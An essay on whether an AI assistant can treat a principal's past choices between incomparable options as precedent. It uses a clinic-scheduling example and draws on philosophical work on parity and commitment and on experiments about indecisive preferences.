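# Using a principal's past resolutions of hard choices as precedent so that an AI assistant asks fewer questions

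## Incomparable options and why an assistant would ask about them

People who give work to an AI assistant rarely tell it everything they want, and on some trade-offs they have no view to give. The director of a clinic may want her patients to get appointments quickly and to see the same doctor each time, yet have no view on how many extra days a patient should wait for a familiar doctor. An assistant that schedules for her will sometimes have to choose between an earlier slot and a later one with the patient's usual doctor. It can ask her to choose, which is a deferral; her choice is a resolution. If the assistant records her resolutions, it can use one as a precedent to settle a later case without asking again. This reduces interruptions for the director, but the assistant may act on a preference she never had.

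Two options are incomparable for a principal (the person or body on whose behalf an assistant acts) when the principal ranks neither above the other and they are not equally good. Standard decision theory rules out such pairs through its completeness axiom, which requires that of any two options either one is better or the two are equal. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that many decision theorists now think a rational person may violate this axiom. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern debate in ethics to a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin on conflicts between kinds of liberty, and then to Joseph Raz, who in 1986 turned attention from clashes between abstract values to choices between particular options.

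### How incomparability differs from ties and from uncertainty

The usual grave example comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), which describes a pupil whose elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 and whose mother now lived only for him. The young man could leave for England and join the Free French Forces, or stay with his mother. Staying was sure to help her, while leaving served a far larger cause but might end with him waiting indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or filling in forms in an office. Sartre found that neither Christian teaching nor Kant's ethics settled the choice, and he told the pupil, "You are free, therefore choose".

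Sartre's version of the case mixes two difficulties. The pupil did not know what his leaving would achieve, and he had no settled way to weigh his country against his mother. Wang removes the first difficulty by supposing that the pupil has an exact forecast of how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him. The choice still looks hard. Uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that some fact would close. A traveller who wants the quieter of two hotels, for example, can find out which it is. When options are incomparable, the chooser may know every relevant fact and still rank neither first.

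A tie is also different. Someone offered two equally good seats at the same concert for the same price is indifferent between them, and the smallest discount on one will make them choose it.

Options can be incomparable even when little is at stake. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which costs less, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. In Wang's view, tossing a coin seems entirely appropriate for this choice but out of place for Sartre's student, though the two choices have the same structure. Most of what people delegate to an assistant is probably closer to the holiday choice than to the student's.

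Philosophers use different terms for these cases. Wang calls such options "incommensurable", a word other philosophers reserve for things that no common unit can measure. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for items with no positive value relation between them, and argues that many hard cases are instead "on a par", meaning comparable by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The broad sense of "incomparable" covers both kinds of case. This sense matters first to an assistant, which has to know that its principal neither ranks one option above the other nor considers them equal, whatever the explanation.

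### The small-improvement test

A person who ranks neither of two options first may be facing a tie or an incomparable pair, and the two can feel alike. The small-improvement test tells them apart. Chang compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better, and then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The improved legal career is better than the original, but Chang thinks it need not be better than the philosophy career, and most people who found the first comparison hard will probably agree. If the two original careers had been equally good, the improved one would have to be better than the philosophy career, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. So the original careers were not tied, even though neither was better.

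The test is reliable only if the judgments that go into it are correct. One of the careers may be better even though the person choosing cannot see which. Philosophers called epistemicists take this view of hard choices in general. They are a minority, but their objection is serious, and Chang has three answers to it.

In one case, you taste a cup of coffee, sharp and full-bodied, and a cup of jasmine tea, soothing and fragrant, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to you than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. This case leaves little room for ignorance, because you have tasted both drinks and you are the authority on which one you like more.

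An epistemicist can accept that ignorance doesn't explain the choice between drinks but maintain that it explains the choice between careers, where nobody has that kind of authority. Chang then describes an appointments committee that must decide which of two candidates has shown more philosophical talent in her writings so far. The members read everything, argue, consult outside opinion, and conclude that neither has shown more. They believe they have evidence that neither is ahead, rather than being unsure which one is. An epistemicist has to explain why careful people would repeatedly make this mistake.

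Her remaining answer doesn't rely on verdicts about particular pairs. The legal career is better than the philosophy career if its salary is high enough, and worse if its salary is low enough. If one dollar can never change it from worse to better, then at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers can't be exactly equal at that salary, because fifty cents more would then make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would change it from worse to better after all.

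This argument looks like the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, which also relies on the claim that one tiny step never matters. Chang denies that the argument is of that type, but a reader who distrusts it can rely on the coffee and tea example instead. That example is also the closest to an assistant's position, because the assistant needs to know what its principal prefers, and she has an authority about her preferences that she would lack about which career is actually better. The match is imperfect, since a director who schedules patients is doing more than reporting a taste.

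### Permissible rankings and the weight range

The small-improvement test detects incomparable options one pair at a time. An assistant needs something more general, a representation of its principal's attitudes from which it can work out which pairs are incomparable. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, supply one. They start from the set of all the preference orderings that a person may permissibly hold, where "permissible" means that the ordering is not an unfitting response to the options. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level. If the permissible orderings disagree about a pair, the two are "incommensurable" in their vocabulary, and incomparable in the broad sense. (They mention a more extreme relation, for which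 Rabinowicz had earlier used the word "incomparability": no permissible ordering ranks the two against each other at all.)

There can be more than one permissible ordering, usually because the options do well on different criteria and nothing fixes how to weigh those criteria against each other. For example, in judging whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, one can reasonably give more weight to science or to music. But on any sensible weighting, Einstein ranks above Salieri, whom the film *Amadeus* portrays as a mediocre composer. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the set of orderings to a jury whose members each weigh the evidence in their own acceptable way, and they suggest that a single conflicted person may be in much the same state as a divided jury.

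One option is better than another only if every permissible ordering places it higher. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" if nearly all the permissible orderings favour it, and they show that this weaker relation is not transitive. Suppose there are four options and three permissible orderings, which from best to worst are (3, 2, 1, 4), (2, 1, 4, 3) and (1, 4, 3, 2). Two of the three place option 2 above option 1, two place 3 above 2, and two place 4 above 3. Someone who acted on each majority would therefore move from option 1 to 2, then to 3, then to 4, and end with an option that all three orderings place below option 1. With more orderings and a longer chain of options, the majorities can be as large as one likes and the result is the same.

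John Broome and others deny that incomparability exists and hold that in such cases it is vague which option is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that relative weights can permissibly vary, but they grant that a defender of vagueness could adopt their model and read each ordering as one admissible way of making "better" precise. This dispute seems to matter little for an assistant, since on both views nothing about the principal singles out one ranking. The dispute with the epistemicists matters more, because if the principal does have a correct ranking that she cannot see, her answer to a question might be a clue to it.

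In its simplest form the model has two criteria, with weight w on the first and 1 minus w on the second. The weight range is the set of values of w that the principal's attitudes leave open, and the principal prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Wang proposes much the same design for AI agents, in which several scoring functions have slightly different weights and the agent has a preference only when all of them agree. The design is conceptual, and Wang did not build or test it. Engineers already use sets of weights in robust optimisation, but they use them to represent uncertainty about which weights are correct, whereas in Wang's design there are no correct weights, even for someone who knows everything.

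### The clinic

The director has now delegated her scheduling to the assistant, which scores each slot for promptness and for continuity of care, meaning how consistently the patient sees the same doctor. She is sure that w, the share of the weight given to promptness, should be at least 0.3 and at most 0.7, but she has no view on where it should fall between those limits.

A patient can have slot A, which scores 8 for promptness and 4 for continuity, or slot B, which scores 4 and 8. If w is the weight on promptness, A's total is 8w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 4w, and B's is 4w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 4w. So A scores higher only if w exceeds 0.5. The range for w includes values on both sides of 0.5. The table adds two improved versions of slot A.

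| Slot | Promptness | Continuity | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| A with continuity 5 | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| A with continuity 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

The small-improvement test confirms that slots A and B are incomparable rather than tied. Raising the continuity of A from 4 to 5 makes it better than the old A at every weight, but B still scores higher at a weight of 0.3, so the director still has no preference. If her weight had been exactly 0.5, A and B would have tied at 6, and the extra point would have made A better.

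With continuity at 7, the improved slot beats B across the whole range of weights, so the assistant can book it without asking, even though B is still better for continuity. Options that involve a conflict between two aims are therefore incomparable only if some of the weights left open favor one option and some favor the other. Because each total changes in a straight line as w changes, a slot that wins at 0.3 and at 0.7 also wins at every weight in between, so the assistant only has to check those two.

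For the original A and B the weights disagree, and the assistant asks.

### Why fewer questions are better

The assistant will ask rather often. Suppose one slot leads by p points on promptness and the other by c points on continuity. The prompter slot wins when w exceeds c/(p + c), and that threshold falls inside the director's range unless one lead is more than 7/3 times as large as the other. The assistant would therefore have to ask her when the leads are 4 and 2, or 5 and 3. In a clinic that fills dozens of slots a day, she could end up doing much of the scheduling herself.

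Wang argues that people often build AI agents precisely so that they no longer have to make certain choices, and that an agent that handed every hard choice back to them would defeat that purpose. A self-driving car, for example, might meet many hard choices on a single trip, and leaving them all to the driver would also create severe safety hazards. Wang expects the same to hold for algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses, and thinks attention to hard choices makes most sense where an agent doesn't have to choose very fast or very often. A scheduling assistant usually has time to ask, since an appointment can wait an hour for an answer, but it would have to ask often.

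One way to end the questions is to fix the weight, as is common practice. Planning software for self-driving cars typically combines safety, comfort, progress and other aims into a single score, using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that the main methods for learning what people want likewise represent a person's preferences by a single reward or utility function, which assumes that those preferences are complete. They mention alternatives, including utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. A clinic assistant with w fixed at 0.5 would treat A and B as tied, so any slight advantage would decide which slot the patient got. It would never ask the director, because it would be using a complete ranking, which she does not have.

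The assistant could also choose at random. This is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fair, but Wang does not think it is always appropriate for incomparable options. Or the assistant could revise its own objectives to settle the choice, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang doubts that any known technology can do this the way people do, and warns that an agent free to change its aims could drift away from its principal's.

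Following precedent could be a middle course between asking every time and applying a fixed weight. Andersson and Herlitz remark that when options are incommensurable by some criteria, other criteria can decide between them, such as which option is "most in line with one's previous choices". They do not defend this criterion. The idea is appealing for the clinic because the director has already thought about the first pair of slots and would like that effort to spare her some later questions.

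Suppose she is asked to choose between A and B and answers "A". She may have tossed a coin, or she may have thought about her patients and come to care more about promptness, but the assistant sees only her answer. Next week it faces another pair of slots that her weight range does not settle, and it has a record of her earlier choice. May it use that choice to settle the new case, and if it does, is it following a preference of hers or inventing one?

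## What a past resolution shows about the principal

If the director answered "A" because she prefers A, her weight on promptness must be above 0.5, and the assistant can drop the lower half of her range. If she tossed a coin, the assistant has learned nothing about her range.

### Four readings of one answer

Wang finds the same ambiguity when a traveller books Lisbon rather than Barcelona. The traveller may have already preferred Lisbon, may have found the two incomparable and picked Lisbon arbitrarily, or may have started without a preference and come to prefer Lisbon after deliberating. The booking is the same in all three cases, so Wang concludes that an AI system trained on such behaviour cannot reliably learn what the traveller values.

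The traveller may also be unsure which city he would enjoy more, and guess. Similarly, the clinic's director might suspect that a patient needs his familiar doctor but, without his notes to hand, guess that another doctor will do. There is a fact that would have settled the question, so her guess can be wrong in a way that an arbitrary choice between incomparable options cannot. If the assistant copies her guess next week, it may repeat a mistake that she would have corrected after reading the notes.

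A preference that the principal forms while deliberating is as much hers as one she already had, even though the assistant's question prompted it. That doesn't settle whether the preference gives her a reason in later cases. If she chose arbitrarily, the assistant has nothing to apply to later cases, because she would have been just as content with the opposite choice.

### Picking

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call arbitrary selection "picking" in their paper "Picking and Choosing". By their definition, a person chooses among alternatives when her taking one of them is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*), and picks when she is strictly indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper in front of a row of Campbell's soup cans, who has a reason to take a can but no reason to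 take one rather than another.

Strict indifference covers only ties. *The Concept of Picking* starts from a wider condition, in which a person's reasons don't single out one option and she falls back on some process unrelated to reasons. This includes incomparable options, so the director can pick between A and B even though they are not equally good. She might also pick when a careful comparison would have given her a preference but wasn't worth her time.

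*The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from holding a formal lottery such as a coin toss. An assistant learns nothing about a principal's preferences from a pick or a coin toss. A hunch is weak evidence of a preference, because the director may be responding to something she knows about the patient but cannot put into words.

A pick made for no reason still has a cause. The director may have tapped the upper of two buttons, or the slot she read last. If the assistant always lists the earlier appointment first, her picks may lean towards early appointments, and after fifty picks it will look as if she prefers them. A regular pattern in her resolutions is therefore not enough to show a preference.

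### What choices from several menus can show

When an experimenter makes someone choose between two options, the choice doesn't show whether that person had a preference. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that whichever option an undecided person picks, someone with complete preferences could have picked it too. Many economists went further and assumed that choices can only reveal complete preferences.

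Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, reject that assumption. They start from the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard consistency condition. If a person would accept x from a menu that also contains y, the axiom rules out her accepting y and turning down x from any other menu that contains both. Eliaz and Ok show that a theory of choice can rest on a weaker axiom, under which a person's choices may show whether she is indifferent or undecided.

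The clinic's slots show how this is possible. The director would accept either A or B if they were the only options. Suppose the assistant adds a version of A with continuity raised from 4 to 5. She would then accept either B or the improved A, but she would reject the original A because the improved one is as prompt and has better continuity. She would now reject A and accept B, although she would have accepted either before the improved A was added. This violation of the standard axiom is the small-improvement test expressed as choices. If A and B had been equally good, she would have accepted only the improved A, and the axiom would have held.

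To apply this method, an observer has to know every option the person would accept from each menu, which economists call a choice correspondence. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), a later discussion of Eliaz and Ok's theory, treats it as an account of such correspondences. The entry "A" records only one accepted option from one menu, so it doesn't show whether the person would also have accepted B.

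One way to collect more evidence is to let people select several options at once, as in the multi-valued choice experiment behind *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021). Another is to watch the same person choose repeatedly. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) adapts Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary at random, and finds that the conditions for indifference are straightforward to state, while those for indecision take more care.

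Wang claims that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly separate incomparability from equality or from uncertainty. The claim seems too strong for equality if the set of choices is rich enough, but it is more plausible for uncertainty. A director who believed that one slot was better but did not know which might also accept either one, and a slight improvement to A might not resolve her doubt.

The table lists what the director would probably do next on each reading of her answer. It distinguishes a choice between equally good options from a choice between incomparable ones.

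| What lay behind "A" | The same pair again | B slightly improved | A chance to postpone at a small cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She already preferred A | A | A, unless its lead was tiny | Declines |
| She picked between equals | Either | Improved B | Declines |
| She picked between incomparable options | Either | Either | May accept, to think further |
| She deliberated and came to prefer A | A | A, unless its lead was tiny | Accepts before deliberating, declines after |
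| She was unsure and guessed | Either, until she learns more | Either | Accepts if she expects to learn more |

The assistant cannot tell from later choices alone whether the principal was guessing about a missing fact or picking between incomparable options. It would have to supply the fact and see whether that settled the matter. It also cannot tell from later choices alone whether she had just formed a preference or had it all along. For that, it would need evidence from before it asked.

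### Asking the same question again

People often give different answers when an experimenter repeats a question about risk. Researchers often take this as evidence against stable and complete preferences (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025). *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports an experiment that shows how common these changes are and what people think they are doing when they make them.

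The participants were 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who chose between pairs of gambles. Each gamble paid one of four amounts with equal chances. Of the ten pairs, six had a clearly better gamble and four were "hard", meaning neither was clearly better. In one hard pair, the students could take an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens, or a safer gamble that paid between 32 and 56. They first saw each pair several times, with other questions in between and no warning that pairs would repeat. Later they answered seven of the pairs three times in a row, knowing the question would stay the same.

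When the repeats were spaced out, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question, as did 71% when the repeats came in a row. Almost all of these differences were on the hard pairs. Between 33% and 51% of students varied their answer on each hard pair, compared with at most 6% on any other pair.

Carelessness does not explain the results well. When students got the same hard question several times in a row, they typically took seven seconds to answer it the first time and two seconds each time after that, which suggests that they were not working it out again. Agranov and Ortoleva asked students why they had switched answers. Of the 52 switchers whose explanations two independent readers classified the same way, 41 had switched on purpose, six had changed their minds, and only one reported being indifferent. And 29% of all students paid a small fee at least once to have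 the computer flip a coin for them.

The pattern also appeared outside small gambles. When 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered one hard question three times for ten times the stakes, 13 varied their answers. Answers also varied for 16 of 47 students choosing between earlier and later payments, and for 24 of 57 choosing between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. The last group was closest to the director's position because their choices affected other people's shares.

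An assistant with one recorded answer to a hard question should therefore consider that the director might have given the other answer a minute later, perhaps on purpose. Most of the students who switched on purpose spoke of hedging or spreading their risks. Agranov and Ortoleva explain this with a model in which a person has several utility functions and values a gamble by the least favourable of them. Within the director's range of weights, slots A and B each have a worst score of 5.2, A at a weight of 0.3 and B at 0.7. An even mixture of the two scores 6.0 at both ends of the range. If she judged by the worst case, she would do better to alternate, giving some patients the early slot and others the familiar doctor. An assistant that recorded one "A" and then always booked the early slot would lose the balance she wanted.

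Yet a director who judged by the worst case would have a complete ranking, since every slot and every mixture has a worst score. Deliberate switching therefore does not prove that the director cannot rank the options. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, find three sources of deliberate randomising: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. They work out which choices a broad range of complete preferences could produce, and treat any others as a sign that the person could not rank the options. Participants often made such choices.

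Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, also designed tasks to separate these explanations. About half their participants made choices that conflict with any model that assumes both complete preferences and certainty independence, the principle that mixing two prospects with the same sure outcome does not change which is preferred. They report that mistakes, distorted probabilities and small unnoticed differences between options could not explain these choices, but a model of incomplete preferences could. A model that kept completeness and dropped certainty independence remained possible, so they needed a further experiment to examine participants' motives.

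It is well established that people change their answers to hard questions, but how often a changed answer reflects incomparability is still unsettled, at least for gambles. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations for mixing, and attributes most of it to stochastic choice, meaning choice with a random component. Incomplete preferences and a taste for hedging were both present but accounted for a small proportion of the observations.

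### Improving an option and offering to wait

Small improvements can distinguish incomparable options from a tie, which repetition alone cannot do. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), participants worked down lists of questions in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied from row to row. One list set a fixed sum of money against an even chance of $20 or nothing. Participants could take either option or randomise between them. Most randomised in most of the questions, and over ranges of value that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". Indifference cannot explain this, because a small improvement to one option would have broken a tie, but hedging could.

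An assistant could try something similar by asking the director, after she answers "A", whether she would still take A if B were one point prompter. If she switches to the improved B, the original slots may have been equal, or they may have been incomparable and she picked B this time. If she stays with A, she may prefer it, or she may have picked it again. To tell these cases apart, the assistant would have to vary the slots in both directions and ask several times, which uses up the time that a precedent was supposed to save.

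Postponement can show indecision with fewer questions. Danan assumes that a person is undecided between two options exactly when they strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either one now. He and Anthony Ziegelmeyer tested this by letting participants choose between a sure gain and a gamble with two equally likely gains, either at once or at a second session. Someone who is indifferent might postpone for no particular reason, so the researchers offered a small bonus for committing immediately, which participants had to give up to keep the choice open.

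Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) conclude in *Are preferences complete?* that preferences are "significantly incomplete", because enough participants postponed their choice. Participants were about as indecisive over riskier gambles as over safer ones. The result depends on the assumption that participants postponed because they were undecided. A participant might instead have had a firm preference that day but expected to need cash more urgently by the second session. However, the gambles were simple and their odds were known, so participants had little else to wait for.

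The clinic director's willingness to wait would be harder to interpret. She may leave a question unanswered because she is with a patient, or answer immediately just to have one less message waiting. An immediate answer is good evidence of a preference only if she knew she could wait, waiting would have done little harm, and she was not just trying to get through her messages.

### Letting the principal say that she has no preference

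The assistant could avoid most of this inference by adding a third button labelled "no preference". Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because respondents would have to tell incomparability apart from indifference and from uncertainty. Wang thinks this requires rigorous conceptual work that the general population cannot be expected to do. A few trained experts could make these distinctions, but they would not represent everyone else.

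Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, come close to testing this doubt. More than 1,300 online participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank two gambles, say they were indifferent, or say they did not know which they preferred. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from her answers and paid her according to what the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never faced. Participants thus had a reason to withhold any answer that would distort the estimate. The director would have the same reason if she knew that the assistant would use her answers as precedents.

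In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they did not know, though they said it in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have used the answer sensibly, since they were slowest when they gave it and tended to give it for gambles that were far apart rather than nearly alike, as one would expect if the options were incomparable rather than tied. The answer "indifferent" followed a different pattern.

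Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether "don't know" meant only that people were unsure of the odds. Among participants who were uncertain how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one comparison they could not make, compared with 36% of those who were certain of their estimate. In a separate version that stated the probability, the share was the same as in the main sample. Most of the indecision therefore came from people's tastes rather than missing information.

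These results count against the strongest form of Wang's doubt, since people with no training in decision theory gave "don't know" answers that were orderly and meaningful. Wang's doubt is also about labelling by whole populations, whereas an assistant with one principal could explain the distinction to her and ask what she meant.

The doubt is more serious when people do *not* press the button. Nielsen and Rigotti also gave participants the same comparisons without the options to say they were indifferent or did not know. For 95% of them, at least one forced choice contradicted a strict preference they had stated when they were free to decline. Some of these reversals must be slips, but they were most frequent on the questions where other participants said they did not know. Nielsen and Rigotti infer that people are unaware of some gaps in their preferences. So the assistant should believe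 the director's "no preference" but treat a confident "A" as weaker evidence than it appears.

Participants violated transitivity, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, far more often when they had to choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found something similar in two experiments with real goods. Participants who could pay a small cost to defer generally chose more consistently, when they did choose, than participants who could not defer. Nielsen and Rigotti add that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple settings, because indecision was rare in the simple settings they tested. When they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, however, 76% of participants reported some indecision. Scheduling patients is presumably closer to the complex version.

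The wording of the third option matters too. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 such questions, 62 participants could answer "flip a coin" and 60 had to name a patient. Participants who could choose the coin did so in 275 of their 930 answers, about 30%.

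When people had to choose between two patients, the more popular patient in each pair got 83% of the votes. In the group that could also flip a coin, that patient's share was 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if the flips are left out. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of counting. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under the forced format, whereas ordinary ties would have split evenly.

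Participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney when the only difference was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. When forced to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. They had noticed the extra drink but did not want it to decide who got the kidney. An assistant that saw only the forced choices would learn a rule favoring lighter drinkers, which most of these participants declined to apply when they could flip a coin.

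Here, "flip a coin" also does not mean that the options are incomparable. The two patients were nearly identical, and the participants may have thought a lottery fairer or wanted to avoid responsibility. In a larger study, with 132 participants in each group and 40 comparisons per person, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations of indecision to each person's answers, and no single one suited everybody. Many people seemed undecided when the patients were about equally deserving, others when both were very deserving. In the model closest to incomparability, a person hesitates unless one patient is better on every feature. This model was not the best fit for any of the 106 people who used the coin. It is a demanding version of incomparability, though, and McElfresh and colleagues offer it as only one way to model conflict between features. Still, the director's third button should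 distinguish "I have no preference" from "toss a coin, to be fair".

If the assistant is a language model, it is unlikely to recognize the director's indecision without the button. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) repeated the coin-flip question with several models. People chose the coin fairly evenly across the scenarios, whereas the models almost always named a patient. Even the model that chose the coin most often did so substantially less than people. Newer models may differ, but a model with this tendency would probably read the director's "A" as a preference even when she was undecided.

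## Whether resolving a hard choice creates a reason for the next one

Suppose the assistant somehow knew that the director had no preference between slots A and B before it asked. Her answer "A" cannot have revealed a preference, but it might have created one, or given her a reason to favour prompt slots from then on. Philosophers disagree about whether a choice can do either.

To see what each view implies, suppose that the next week another patient can have slot C, which leads by 5 points on promptness, or slot D, which leads by 4 points on continuity. C scores higher overall if the weight on promptness exceeds 4/9 (about 0.44). That threshold is inside the director's range, so the assistant must ask her again unless her answer about A and B changed something.

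### Committing to an option and drifting into it

Chang (2017) thinks a choice between options on a par can create a new reason, but only if the person commits. *Hard Choices* distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts that don't depend on the chooser's will, from "will-based" reasons, which come from an act of will. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can commit to a feature of one option and so make that feature a new reason to choose it. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. The excitement was already a given reason to choose that career, but it is now a will-based reason too, and she may have most reason to become a philosopher.

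Another person in the same position might drift into law because it is the easiest path or would please his parents, without committing to any feature of a legal career. Chang considers this rational too, since he does not act against his given reasons, but drifting gives him no new reasons.

The idea that willing something can make it a reason is contentious. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, defends it with the example of personal relationships. Committing to Harry may give you a special reason to give him a kidney that you didn't have before. Chang denies that the commitment is just a belief that Harry is exceptionally valuable, because other people could believe that on the same evidence without being committed to him. She thinks that to commit to him is, at its core, to will that his interests be a reason for you. A sceptic could say that years of living with Harry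 explain the reason just as well. Another objection is that people who can create reasons could create a reason to commit murder. Chang replies that the will can create reasons only within limits set by given reasons, which are the reasons we have independently of our will.

Most of her examples are careers and loved ones, but she says that choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven can be hard in the same way. Choosing between appointment slots presumably can be too. But a director who taps "A" between seeing two patients has probably drifted, in which case she has gained no new reason to choose C over D.

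If she did commit, her reasons in the next case depend on what she committed to. A commitment to promptness gives her an additional reason to choose C, but a commitment to sparing one anxious patient another week of waiting has no bearing on the next patient. The assistant can't tell from its record which commitment she made, because the record contains only the letter "A".

Even a commitment to promptness may not last until the next week. Chang contrasts commitments with what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which a person follows a plan that takes account of her past choices and binds her later ones. A commitment need not depend on past choices, and the person can undo it "even in the next moment", as people do when they get cold feet. So a commitment doesn't work as a precedent by itself. It is both an event and a continuing state, and it supplies reasons for as long as the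 state lasts. The assistant may have a record of the director making the commitment, but it needs to know whether the director is still committed.

Even from fifty answers in favour of prompt slots, the assistant could not tell whether the principal had committed to that choice or drifted into it. Chang allows that a person can commit without any conscious decision, as when someone finds after several years that most of her plans involve Harry. But someone from a family of lawyers can drift into law and practise it for decades without committing to it.

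### Choosing without making the option better

Joseph Raz gives the will a smaller role. As *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) describes his view, a person can use reason to check which options are eligible, but not to choose between eligible options that are incomparable. She makes that choice by will, and it is arbitrary but still justified because the option she takes is eligible.

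The director's choosing an option doesn't make it better than the alternative. After she takes A, the case for continuity is as strong as before, and she is as free to choose D the next week as if she had never taken A. If an assistant books C because she once took A, the booking is consistent with her reasons, since C is eligible. But her reasons don't favour C, and the assistant could have defended D equally well.

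Chang criticises this view using one of Raz's examples. You can have a pear or a banana, the two are incomparable, and you want the pear. Raz holds that your wanting the pear is not one of the reasons being compared, but that it can make choosing the pear rational. Chang replies that if the want is relevant to which fruit you should choose, it should have counted from the start, and the pear was better all along. If it isn't relevant, bringing it in later changes the question. Raz's defenders can answer that a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no overall reason against it. That answer seems adequate for choosing between fruits, and probably for choosing between most appointment slots.

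Boot raises a similar problem for Chang. When options are on a par, neither is better, so one can rationally choose either, as when they are incomparable. Chang told Boot in correspondence that the will determines what one should do in such cases. Boot concludes that a choice between options on a par is no less arbitrary than one between Raz's incomparable options.

Boot seems to be right about the moment of choice, since the director's given reasons didn't favor committing to promptness over continuity. But an assistant with a record of past choices is concerned with what happens afterwards, and there Chang's and Raz's views still differ. Chang holds that the director has a new reason for as long as she stays committed, while Raz holds that she has only the reasons she started with.

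### Weights that a decision assigns

Robert Nozick's view in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) is the closest to following precedent. *Meeting 7* (2019), a handout for a Harvard course on the book, explains that on this view the reasons for and against an action don't come with precise weights. In at least some cases, a person gives them weights while deliberating, so the process is "not one of discovering . . . weights but of assigning them". She can decide how much a reason counts, but not whether something is a reason. The weights she assigns are inexact but definite enough to rank some options above others, and they set a precedent for her later decisions.

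This fits the clinic closely. If the director deliberates and chooses A, she narrows her range to the weights between 0.5 and 0.7. Slot C beats D at every weight in that interval, so the assistant can book C without asking. But if one of the next two slots led by 3 on promptness and the other led by 4 on continuity, the threshold would be 4/7, or about 0.57, which is inside the new interval. So even on the view most favourable to precedent, one decision leaves some later cases open.

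An assistant that took her answer as evidence of a weight she already had would do the same calculation and make the same booking. The difference appears when she later gives an answer that doesn't fit. If she had a fixed weight all along, one of her answers was a mistake or the assistant misread it. If she assigned the weight herself, she may have assigned a new one. The proposal doesn't make weights permanent, and a person who could set one once can presumably set it again, as a court can overturn its own precedent. In that case, the assistant should follow her latest decision and not average it with the old one.

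Nozick wanted the proposal to explain free will, so he needed decisions to be neither determined in advance nor arbitrary. He suggested that a decision might avoid arbitrariness by being "self-subsuming", meaning that the weights it assigns support a general principle that calls for assigning those same weights. For example, the director might adopt the principle that her clinic puts speed first whenever the other reasons leave a choice open. If she used this principle to decide which principle to adopt, she would choose the same one. The same would be true of a principle that put continuity first, and according to the handout, conflicting decisions could all be self-subsuming. Nozick eventually rejected the proposal because he doubted that self-subsumption made a decision nonarbitrary.

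His doubt is a smaller problem for an assistant than for a theory of free will. A weight can be arbitrary in origin and still be the director's own, and if it is, the assistant has good reason to use it. But the assistant cannot claim that the weight was correct. If the director tapped "A" without deliberating, the proposal gives no grounds for thinking that she assigned any weights.

### Treating like cases alike

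The director might have a reason to repeat her choice just because the new case resembles the old one, even if her weights haven't changed. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) notes that someone who goes to the cinema two weeks in a row need not choose both films on a similar basis. The maxim that like cases should be decided alike applies only where justice is at stake. In such cases, deciding two similar cases differently can be a wrong in addition to any wrong in either decision.

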